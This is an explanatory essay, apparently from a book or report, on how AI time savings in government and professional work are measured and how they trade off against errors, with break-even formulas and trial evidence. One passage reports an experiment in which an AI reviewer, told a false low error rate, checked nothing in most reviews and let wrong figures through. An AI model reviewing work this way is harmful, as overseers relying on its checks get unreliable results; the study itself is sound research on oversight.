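Unlike the Home Office's figure, which started from logged cases, the British government's best-known AI saving is based on answers to a multiple-choice question. In late 2024, 20,000 government employees received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

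The service surveyed people towards the end of the trial and got 7,115 responses. The survey asked them to estimate how much time Copilot saved them each day, the kind of estimate that the programmers in Becker and colleagues' study got wrong. The options ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. Nobody could report that Copilot had slowed them down, so anyone it did slow down was counted as saving little or no time, which would raise the average. Counting the top range as 60 minutes has the opposite effect, because it understates the largest savings.

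Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 13 working days over a full working year. The service points out that the savings are self-reported and that it couldn't identify how people spent the time. Ministers were less guarded in a written statement to both Houses, published as UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), which described the methodology as robust and the impact on time savings as strong. The press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, went on to mention the government's drive to save £45 billion.

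The release also credited the technology with helping Work Coaches, who advise job seekers, give support faster. DWP (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation of its Copilot trial, states that frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access to Copilot, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Microsoft published its own version of the release. In Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, the saving becomes the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back. The figure fits a simple calculation:

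20,000 people × 13 days ÷ 230 working days a year ≈ 1,130 years.

This assumes that the 12,885 people who didn't answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. They probably saved less. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the total falls to about 400 years. The true total is presumably between the two figures, if the respondents' estimates are accurate.

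Multiplying the years saved by the annual cost of employing someone gives their value in money. At an assumed £50,000 a year, 1,130 years is worth about £57 million and 400 years about £20 million. But a department only has that money to spend if it employs fewer people or avoids hiring more. Otherwise the benefit is whatever extra work people do in the time, and its value may be higher or lower than their pay. Twenty-six minutes saved in small pieces across a day is difficult to turn into either lower staffing or extra work. These calculations also leave out the cost of any work that gets worse, which has to be subtracted from the total.

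The Department for Work and Pensions tried to improve on the survey by adding a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, adjusted for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The department acknowledges that the answers were still self-reported, that nobody had measured how staff worked before the trial, and that licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues.

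The most cautious evaluation was the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, staff kept a diary of each task, how long it took with Copilot, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. The evaluation counted time spent on a task as lost if staff didn't use the output or only did the task because they had Copilot. This undervalues new tasks that were worth doing, but it avoids the overcounting that METR suspected in its survey.

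| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment barely changes the saving on drafting but removes most of the saving on data analysis and editing. Even the adjusted figures depend on people's guesses about how long the task would have taken without AI, and only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary.

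The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, though it hadn't set out to measure this and collected little data on it. Some staff said they used the time for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may benefit the person and their work, but it shouldn't be counted as money saved. Staff in legal and policy roles, whose work depends most on context and exact wording, found Copilot less suitable than others did.

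Evaluators also watched 11 people do short exercises, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the results blind for accuracy, from 1 to 5.

| Exercise | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
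| Analysing data | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The Department for Business and Trade warns that the differences may come from who happened to take part, since each row compares three people with two or three others. The exercise is still a useful small example of a better pilot because it measured accuracy as well as time. Copilot users made slides 42% faster and summarised reports 70% faster, so both would count as successes on time alone. Their summaries were more accurate than those written unaided, but their slides were much less accurate.

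## When people check less, what do the saved minutes cost?

The Copilot users made slides faster, but the slides were less accurate. Whether that was a good trade depends on what happens when someone relies on an inaccurate slide, which working times don't measure.

Formulas for time saved often assume that the worker catches every mistake. In *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the programmer Glyph adds up the time spent writing a prompt, waiting for the answer and checking it, then divides by the share of answers that are good enough. In one example, each attempt takes 11 minutes and half of them succeed, so a task that takes 45 minutes by hand takes 22 with AI. Glyph expects people to underestimate their checking time, and notes that errors the check misses can cause further damage that is harder to model. That damage can outweigh the saving. If using AI leaves an error in one more finished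 task out of every twenty, and each error takes ten hours to fix, fixing them takes an average of 30 minutes per task, which is more than the 23 minutes saved.

### The break-even error cost

Lijo proposes accounts that include these errors. An evaluator needs the average working time and the share of finished work that contains an error, both with AI and without it. If T_A is the average time with AI and T_B the average time without, the time saved is

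τ = 1 − T_A ÷ T_B.

The excess escaped errors, δ, are the share of finished work containing an error with AI, minus the share without. The break-even error cost is then

λ* = τ × T_B ÷ δ,

or the minutes saved per task divided by the additional errors per task.

Suppose a tool cuts a 90-minute task to 72 minutes but lets through three more errors in every hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, workers save 1,800 minutes, or ten hours for each extra error. The tool saves time overall only if an extra error takes less than ten hours to deal with, on average. A colleague who spots a wrong figure the same afternoon may need ten minutes to correct it, but a wrong figure that has already gone into a court filing may take more than ten hours.

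The same formula applies to a tool that makes people slower but more accurate. If it adds 18 minutes per task and prevents three errors per hundred tasks, the tool is justified when preventing one error is worth more than 600 minutes of work. The calculation is unnecessary if a tool is faster and no less accurate, or slower and no more accurate.

Lijo took the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it produces and compare the result with what the health service is willing to pay. He replaces money with minutes and health with errors. He doesn't suggest a standard number of minutes for an error, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. An evaluator can report the break-even number without knowing how many minutes an error is actually worth, but whoever decides on deployment has to estimate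 that.

The result is only as reliable as the error count. If the true increase in the example is six errors per hundred, the break-even point falls to 300 minutes per error, and if there is no increase, the tool is a net gain however serious an error is. A pilot with a few hundred cases is usually too small to distinguish these possibilities.

### Consultants with a model that was wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows this calculation. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to write prompts.

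About half of them, 373 consultants, worked on a business case designed so that the model would get it wrong. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet of sales data looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 tended to miss this when given the same material.

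| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Minutes saved | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | | | |
| AI | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.8 | 13.9 | 49 minutes |
| AI and training | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 11.5 | 24.5 | 47 minutes |

The consultants with AI were faster and more often wrong. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on this case only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Doing the case without AI took nearly 38 minutes, so redoing it that way would leave about ten minutes to discover the error. A client who had already invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than 48 minutes of a consultant's time is worth.

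The 48-minute figure is imprecise. Uncertainty in the error rates by itself gives a break-even range of about 28 minutes to three hours for AI alone, and 33 to 83 minutes for AI with training. Even three hours is a low estimate of the harm from bad strategic advice.

The wrong answers may also have been harder to catch. Graders who didn't know the correct answer scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how coherent and persuasive it was. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without, after adjusting for other differences. The break-even calculation assumes that an error does the same harm whether or not the worker used AI. If a manager notices a badly argued mistake but lets a well-argued one through, that assumption fails, and AI makes errors more harmful as well as more common.

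The consultants had no obvious reason to rush. Their performance in the experiment could affect their annual bonus, but the firm rewarded good work within the deadline, not finishing early. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied on the AI too much.

In the other half of the experiment, AI improved both speed and quality, so there was no trade-off between them. The remaining 385 consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Compared with those who worked without AI, consultants who used it completed about 12% more of the tasks, reached the last one about 25% sooner, and received quality scores 30% to 34% higher. Footwear design experts who didn't know which consultants had used AI later regraded the answers and found an even larger improvement in quality.

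Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the two halves to be similarly complex. A firm that piloted AI only on the shoe tasks would have had good reason to deploy it and no warning about the brand case. The break-even cost for a whole job depends on how often such cases come up. If AI saved 11.5 minutes on every task but increased errors as much as it did in the brand case on only one task in ten, the break-even cost would be about 470 minutes instead of 47.

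We can't estimate that proportion from the experiment, because it included only one task that the model handled badly. GPT-4 is also far behind today's models, which may well solve the case. The experiment still shows what skilled people did when an AI gave them a plausible wrong answer on familiar work.

### How much checking is worthwhile

More checking might have saved some of the consultants from the wrong answer, but it would have taken time, and at some point another minute of checking is no longer worth it. Lijo works out where that point is with a formula from search theory, which grew out of US Navy research in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

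1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a worker finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each additional minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

Let q be the share of AI drafts that contain an error, R the minutes it takes to fix an error the worker finds, and c the minutes an escaped error costs later. Catching an error saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking catches an error with a probability of roughly q ÷ κ, so it saves about q × (c − R) ÷ κ minutes. This is more than the minute it takes only if q is above the threshold

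q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

Below the threshold, the worker should use the draft unchecked. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose κ is 5, fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and each error that escapes leads to 600 lost minutes. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each draft for 5 × ln(10 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 12.3 minutes. After these checks, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error.

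| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Until an AI is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate. The worker stops checking when the remaining risk of an error is 0.85%, because at that point another minute of checking saves exactly one minute of work later. With a better AI, the worker starts closer to that level of risk and reaches it sooner.

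In the model, making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If the tool shows the source next to each figure and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%. When 10% of drafts contain errors, the worker checks for only 7.9 minutes and lets through half as many errors as before.

In the model, a worker who keeps checking will eventually find any error. That is plausible for figures copied from company accounts, but less so for judgment tasks. A caseworker can reread a summary many times without noticing that it omits a detail from the interview. Suppose checking can never find a fifth of the errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error, 2% contain one that nobody will catch, so about 2.85% of finished work is wrong. With a better AI that makes errors in 3% of drafts, that falls to about 1.45%, so better AI does lead to more accurate work when checking can't find some errors.

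The exact formulas also depend on the shape of the detection curve, and Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails with other shapes. If the worker stops at the first error instead of checking for a fixed time, the share of escaped errors is no longer quite constant. It drops from 0.85% to 0.77% when 10% of drafts are faulty, and to 0.60% when 30% are, so the AI with fewer faulty drafts leads to slightly worse finished work.

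### Trusting the AI too much, and other reasons not to check

Suppose the worker believes that 1% of drafts contain an error when the true share is 10%. The worker checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and finds fewer errors to repair, which together saves about 12 minutes per task. But errors now remain in 8.5% of finished work instead of 0.85%. Each one loses 600 minutes, so the additional errors lose about 46 minutes per task. The worker's misplaced trust therefore loses a net 33.5 minutes per task, although a time-saved metric would show a gain of 12.

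Trusting the AI too little leads to smaller losses than trusting it too much. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is spends too long checking, but loses only about seven minutes per task. The exact losses depend on the detection curve, but Lijo proves that for any curve, a worker who overrates the AI checks no more and lets through at least as many errors as one who judges it correctly.

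A worker may also have good reasons not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The workers judge the AI's reliability correctly, but an error harms them less than it harms their employer. In an illustrative example, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. Workers who find the task laborious and are bad at spotting errors still get the best outcome for themselves by delegating it without checking, although the employer gets worse work.

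Lijo's numbers show how large this effect can be. If the worker bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an error, the worker's threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. With errors in 10% of drafts, the worker checks nothing, and the organisation loses about 42 minutes per task compared with the best amount of checking. Warning this worker about automation bias wouldn't help, because the worker isn't biased. The organisation would have to make errors matter more to the worker or make checking easier.

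Huang and colleagues also find that a small change in a worker's ability to verify, or in the quality of the AI, can make the worker go from checking carefully to not checking at all. As a result, better AI can lower the quality of some people's work. In Lijo's model, this doesn't happen to workers who judge the AI correctly, check for a fixed time and bear the full consequences of errors, but few employees bear the full consequences.

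The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have cared less about a wrong answer in an experiment than they would with a real client. Lijo points out that an experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the AI is wrong.

Research on older kinds of automation supports the idea that people check reliable systems less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task manually. Checking less is not a fault in itself, since the model's recommended level of checking is also lower for reliable AI.

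People may also check wrong answers no more often than right ones. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw a language model's answers with no sign of uncertainty did not check the wrong ones significantly more often. When the system displayed how uncertain each answer was, about 51% reported searching the internet when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right. That is an improvement, but participants still reported no search for nearly half of the wrong answers.

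Asking people whether they check AI output is a poor substitute for measuring the time they spend checking, because a one-minute check and a twelve-minute check would both count as a yes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking, for example by comparing the output with other online sources.

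### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI systems that review other AI systems' work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted briefs containing nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo put a wrong figure into some of them. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

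When Lijo told the reviewer, Sonnet, the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of these reviews Sonnet checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of its reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, no errors escaped on the same drafts. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the escaped errors lost 135 minutes per draft. The reduced checking would have saved time overall only if each escaped error lost less than about 95 minutes, and the instructions set that loss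 at 600.

The reviewer missed all of these errors because it hadn't looked. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

This is evidence that false confidence can make an AI reviewer faster and less accurate, but it doesn't show how people would behave. Lijo tested one reviewer model with its costs written into the instructions, so the results partly reflect the model following those instructions. He also inserted all the errors himself. The experiment is small, and he published it alone as a preprint, with Claude helping to write the code, run the experiment and draft the text. He fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run, which makes it less likely that he picked a favourable result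 afterwards.

The experiment also found evidence against checking. Haiku's 140 briefs contained no errors before Lijo added some. In a separate comparison, the reviewer knew nothing about Haiku's record, checked every line of 20 unaltered drafts and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, took 3.2 times as long, and was no more accurate.

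### When checking can stop

An organisation that wants to stop checking needs to know that the AI's error rate is below the threshold q†. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to work out how many drafts the organisation has to audit before it stops. If the audits find no errors, it needs about 3 ÷ q† drafts to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold.

A threshold of 0.85% requires 352 drafts in a row without an error. If 0.85% of drafts really contained an error, the chance of finding none in 352 would be only 5%. One error among them would raise the number needed to about 560. The drafts also have to be of the same kind as the ones that will go unchecked, because a clean record on straightforward asylum interviews is weak evidence about confused ones.

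From Haiku's 140 clean briefs, we can conclude that fewer than about 2.1% contain errors. A full check was worthwhile in the experiment only at 4.5% or above, so the review could safely have been skipped at those prices. But 140 clean briefs are too few to justify skipping it for the worker in the earlier example, whose threshold is 0.85%. Whether an AI with this record needs checking depends on how serious its errors are and how easy they are to find.

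The number of audits needed rises quickly with the stakes. If an escaped error creates 100 hours of work instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 0.08% and the organisation needs around 3,600 clean audits. All these numbers hold only if auditors find every error. If they miss half, they need to audit about twice as many drafts.

Auditing takes many hours, but it can still save time overall. If each of the 352 audits takes half an hour, the total is 176 hours. An organisation that saves 12.3 minutes per draft by no longer checking recovers that time after about 860 drafts. Auditing first and then dropping the check may be worthwhile for a task that staff do thousands of times a year, but for a rare kind of decision there may never be enough drafts to audit.

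### Can all harm be priced in minutes?

Measuring the harm of an error in minutes makes sense if the main harm is having to redo the work, but it is harder to accept if the error sends a refugee back to persecution. Health services have faced a similar problem for decades, because they have to decide how much money to spend on extending or improving people's lives.

A public body can put a price on harm, but the price depends on the circumstances. NICE, which recommends treatments to the English health service, measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Since April 2026, its standard cost-effectiveness threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For very rare diseases, the threshold can rise to between £100,000 and £300,000.

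A faster but less accurate tool resembles a cheaper but less effective treatment. In *Caveat emptor NICE*, Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015) criticise NICE for never considering such treatments. They argue that if a cheaper treatment loses two quality-adjusted life years but frees enough money to gain three elsewhere, the health service should use it. By the same reasoning, a department should accept a few more errors if staff can use the saved time to do more good than those errors do harm.

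That argument depends on how staff use the time. Critics of Dowie and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee the money saved will produce more health elsewhere. Dowie and colleagues reply that the effects of paying for an expensive new treatment are equally hard to trace, because nobody knows which other services will lose money. But they can use estimates of how much health the service produces on average with its money. Evaluators of AI tools often have no comparable estimate of what staff achieve with an extra 20 minutes.

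People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Wang, Yan and Li (2025) reviewed studies that compared how much people would pay for a health benefit with how much they would want in return for giving it up. In the median study, they wanted 1.61 times as much. Suppose a tool breaks even when an error is as bad as losing 600 minutes. A department that applied this ratio would deploy the tool only if an error were as bad as losing less than about 373 minutes. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 29, however, so 1.61 does not apply everywhere. Dowie and colleagues reject any such adjustment in public policy, because it favours people who would lose from a change over people who would gain just as much.

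Their answer to an objection based on rights is less convincing outside medicine. They argue that people who fall ill in future have no right to the more effective treatment, since they never had it. But a refugee's right to protection comes from the law and doesn't depend on how caseworkers used to handle claims. Deciding other claims sooner may do a lot of good, but it doesn't make up for wrongly refusing a refugee's claim.

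Even where it is acceptable to express the harm from errors in hours, an average can mislead. Suppose 99 errors in a hundred each do harm equivalent to one hour, and the last does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours. The average is about 11 hours, but a pilot that finds ten errors will probably include only the minor ones and give an estimate of one hour. A shift from wrongful grants to wrongful refusals doesn't show up either, because δ is zero if the total number of errors stays the same.

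The break-even cost can still be useful when people can't agree on how to value a wrong decision, because it shows how low that value must be to justify deploying the tool. The Home Office's summary tool saved 23 minutes per case in its pilot. If it also caused one more wrong decision in every hundred cases, the break-even cost would be 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours of a caseworker's time. If it caused five more, an increase the pilot would probably have missed, the break-even cost would be less than eight hours. Anyone who justified the tool by the time it saves would then have to argue that avoiding a wrong asylum decision is worth less than one working day of a caseworker's time.

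## Does working faster mean deliberating less?

Whether a time-saving tool leads to more wrong decisions depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. A caseworker reading a long asylum interview might spend ten minutes looking for the passage about an arrest, and a summary that gives the page number saves those minutes at no loss. But while searching, the caseworker might also notice that the claimant gave two different dates for the arrest, wonder whether the interpreter made a mistake, and look up which calendar people use in the claimant's country. This is deliberation, because the caseworker is gathering evidence, noticing where it conflicts and considering other explanations. If the tool cuts time spent on this work, the decision may get worse, but the measured time saved would be the same.

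### Better evidence or a lower standard of proof

The drift-diffusion model is a standard account in psychology of how decision time and accuracy are related. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) describes a person choosing between two options as taking in partly noisy pieces of evidence and keeping a running total of how far they favour one option over the other. The person decides when the total reaches the threshold for either option. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate, because the noise has more time to average out.

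*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) provides the formulas. If v is the average rate at which evidence favours the correct option, a is the threshold and the noise is 1, then

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va))

average time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(va),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. Suppose a caseworker starts with v = 0.2 and a = 5, and we measure time in minutes.

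| | Evidence rate v | Threshold a | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 19 minutes |
| Better evidence | 0.4 | 5 | 98% | 12 minutes |
| Lower threshold | 0.2 | 3.78 | 82% | 12 minutes |
| Better evidence and lower threshold | 0.4 | 2.5 | 88% | 5 minutes |

A search tool that quickly finds the relevant passages might double the rate at which the caseworker gathers evidence. The caseworker then saves 37% of the time and makes about two wrong decisions in a hundred instead of 12. A fluent summary that makes the case feel settled might instead lower the caseworker's threshold for deciding. That also saves 37% of the time, but the caseworker gets 18 in a hundred wrong. The lower threshold saves seven minutes per case and adds about six errors per hundred cases, so it breaks even if each error is as bad as losing a little under two hours of work.

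In the last row, the caseworker has better evidence but stops much sooner, and is as accurate as before. A pilot would show a 75% time saving with no loss of quality. That may be a good use of the tool, but the department would have given up the chance to decide 98% of cases correctly at 12 minutes each, probably without knowing it had a choice.

These minutes are only an illustration. Psychologists typically apply the model to very fast choices between two options, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* points out, and nobody has shown that it describes a morning's casework. Evidence about an asylum claim doesn't arrive at a steady rate, and a doctor usually has more than two diagnoses to choose from. But whatever the exact formulas, if people can finish sooner either by learning faster or by deciding on less evidence, you can't tell from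 their working times which they did.

### When more deliberation doesn't help

In the model, accuracy improves less and less as time per case increases. At the original rate of evidence, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 increases accuracy from 88% to 98%, but each case takes 48 minutes instead of 19. Raising it to 15 adds another 26 minutes per case and improves accuracy by less than two percentage points.

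Bogacz and colleagues prove that each of several goals has a best threshold, including goals that give extra weight to accuracy. For the accounting in the previous section, the best threshold is the one that minimizes working time plus time lost to errors. If each error adds 600 minutes, the total is lowest when the caseworker spends 44 minutes per case and gets 98% right. If each error adds only 60 minutes, the total is lowest at about seven minutes per case and 75% right, so a caseworker who spends 19 minutes on such cases is deliberating too long.

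More deliberation can even make a decision worse if the evidence is misleading. Suppose a summary leaves out the details that support a claimant's story, so the remaining evidence points the wrong way and v is −0.2. With a threshold of 5, the caseworker decides correctly only 12% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 3.78 raises this to 18%, because noise more often tips the decision the right way. Rereading the same bad summary makes the caseworker more confident in the wrong answer. The extra time helps only if the caseworker spends it on something else, such as the interview.

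Office records may also make deliberation look harmful when it isn't. People make most of their errors on cases where the evidence is weak, and those cases take longer, so slow decisions are often less accurate than quick ones. Krajbich credits the psychologist Roger Ratcliff with building this pattern into the model in 1978. A manager who compared quick and slow decisions might conclude that staff should think less, although rushing the slow cases would have led to even more errors.

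### Doctors with flawed advice

Researchers can test whether people weigh AI advice or just accept it by controlling when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

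| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three doctors who didn't know which group they were marking scored the reasoning. The scores cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference comes from the flawed cases, and the gap there would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

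The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT and use ordinary reference material. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training didn't make them immune to automation bias, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

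The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases is much worse than a doctor would normally get, so the average harm in practice would be smaller. The trial does show that doctors' accuracy fell when the advice got worse, even though they had the knowledge and reference material to check it.

### Whether the AI should speak first

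A hospital could try to protect deliberation by making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which people were more accurate and relied less on the AI when they saw its recommendation after making their own initial decision.

A trial with 70 American doctors did not find that advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's answers first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers using conventional resources, then saw the AI's and could revise.

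| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | | |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 631 seconds |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 688 seconds |

The three-point gap and the 57-second difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and was no longer easy to attribute to chance, but they only decided on that analysis afterwards. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

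So the order that required less independent thinking was, if anything, faster and better. That makes sense because the AI alone scored 87% on average, so a doctor who simply adopted its answers would usually have done better. Everett and colleagues didn't add errors to the AI's advice, so their trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The advice did sometimes do harm. After doctors saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

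The conventional score is also less reliable than it seems because it comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second. These doctors had watched a demonstration of the procedure and may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. The trial had no group that worked entirely without AI, so the times show which order was faster but not whether AI saved time.

The second opinion wasn't independent either. The doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers. Yet in a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had reached independently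 on the same case only 3% of the time.

If the AI sees a doctor's answers before giving a second opinion, the doctor may take its agreement as confirmation, even though the agreement partly reflects those answers. A simple remedy is for the software to give the AI the case without the doctor's answers and compare the two judgments afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports going further and combining the two independent judgments, which it found more accurate than having the AI advise the person.

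### Designs that make people think

Doctors and pilots used procedures to interrupt hasty decisions long before anyone applied them to AI. Researchers call these procedures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists, "diagnostic time-outs", and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In software, they may delay the AI's answer or require people to give their own first.

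*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an influential test of the idea. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made a suggestion, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it with an explanation straight away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs.

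But people who had no AI did better still on those meals. They picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 8% for people with a plain suggestion. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with plain suggestions. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no measurable difference. People chose correctly 57% of the time with them and 56% without them. This implies that people with the forcing designs did roughly five points worse when the AI was right, presumably because they sometimes rejected good suggestions.

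Another approach is to change the advice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to explain why the content is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to pick out illegal posts from a mock social media feed and choose which provision of German law each one broke. A third had no AI, a third received a single recommendation with a short reason, and a third received arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone with AI, the advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

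| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, even though the researchers had made the case for the wrong provision stronger than the others. The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible. People more easily rejected a provision unrelated to the post, whichever kind of advice they had.

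The evidence for the arguments' drawbacks is weaker. The 4.7-point loss in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, and the evidence that the arguments slowed people down is borderline. If we take the figures at face value, the arguments raise accuracy by 28 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 4.7 points when it is right, so they lead to more correct reports overall if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. An evaluator who timed people only on cases the AI got right would find that the single recommendation was faster and no less accurate.

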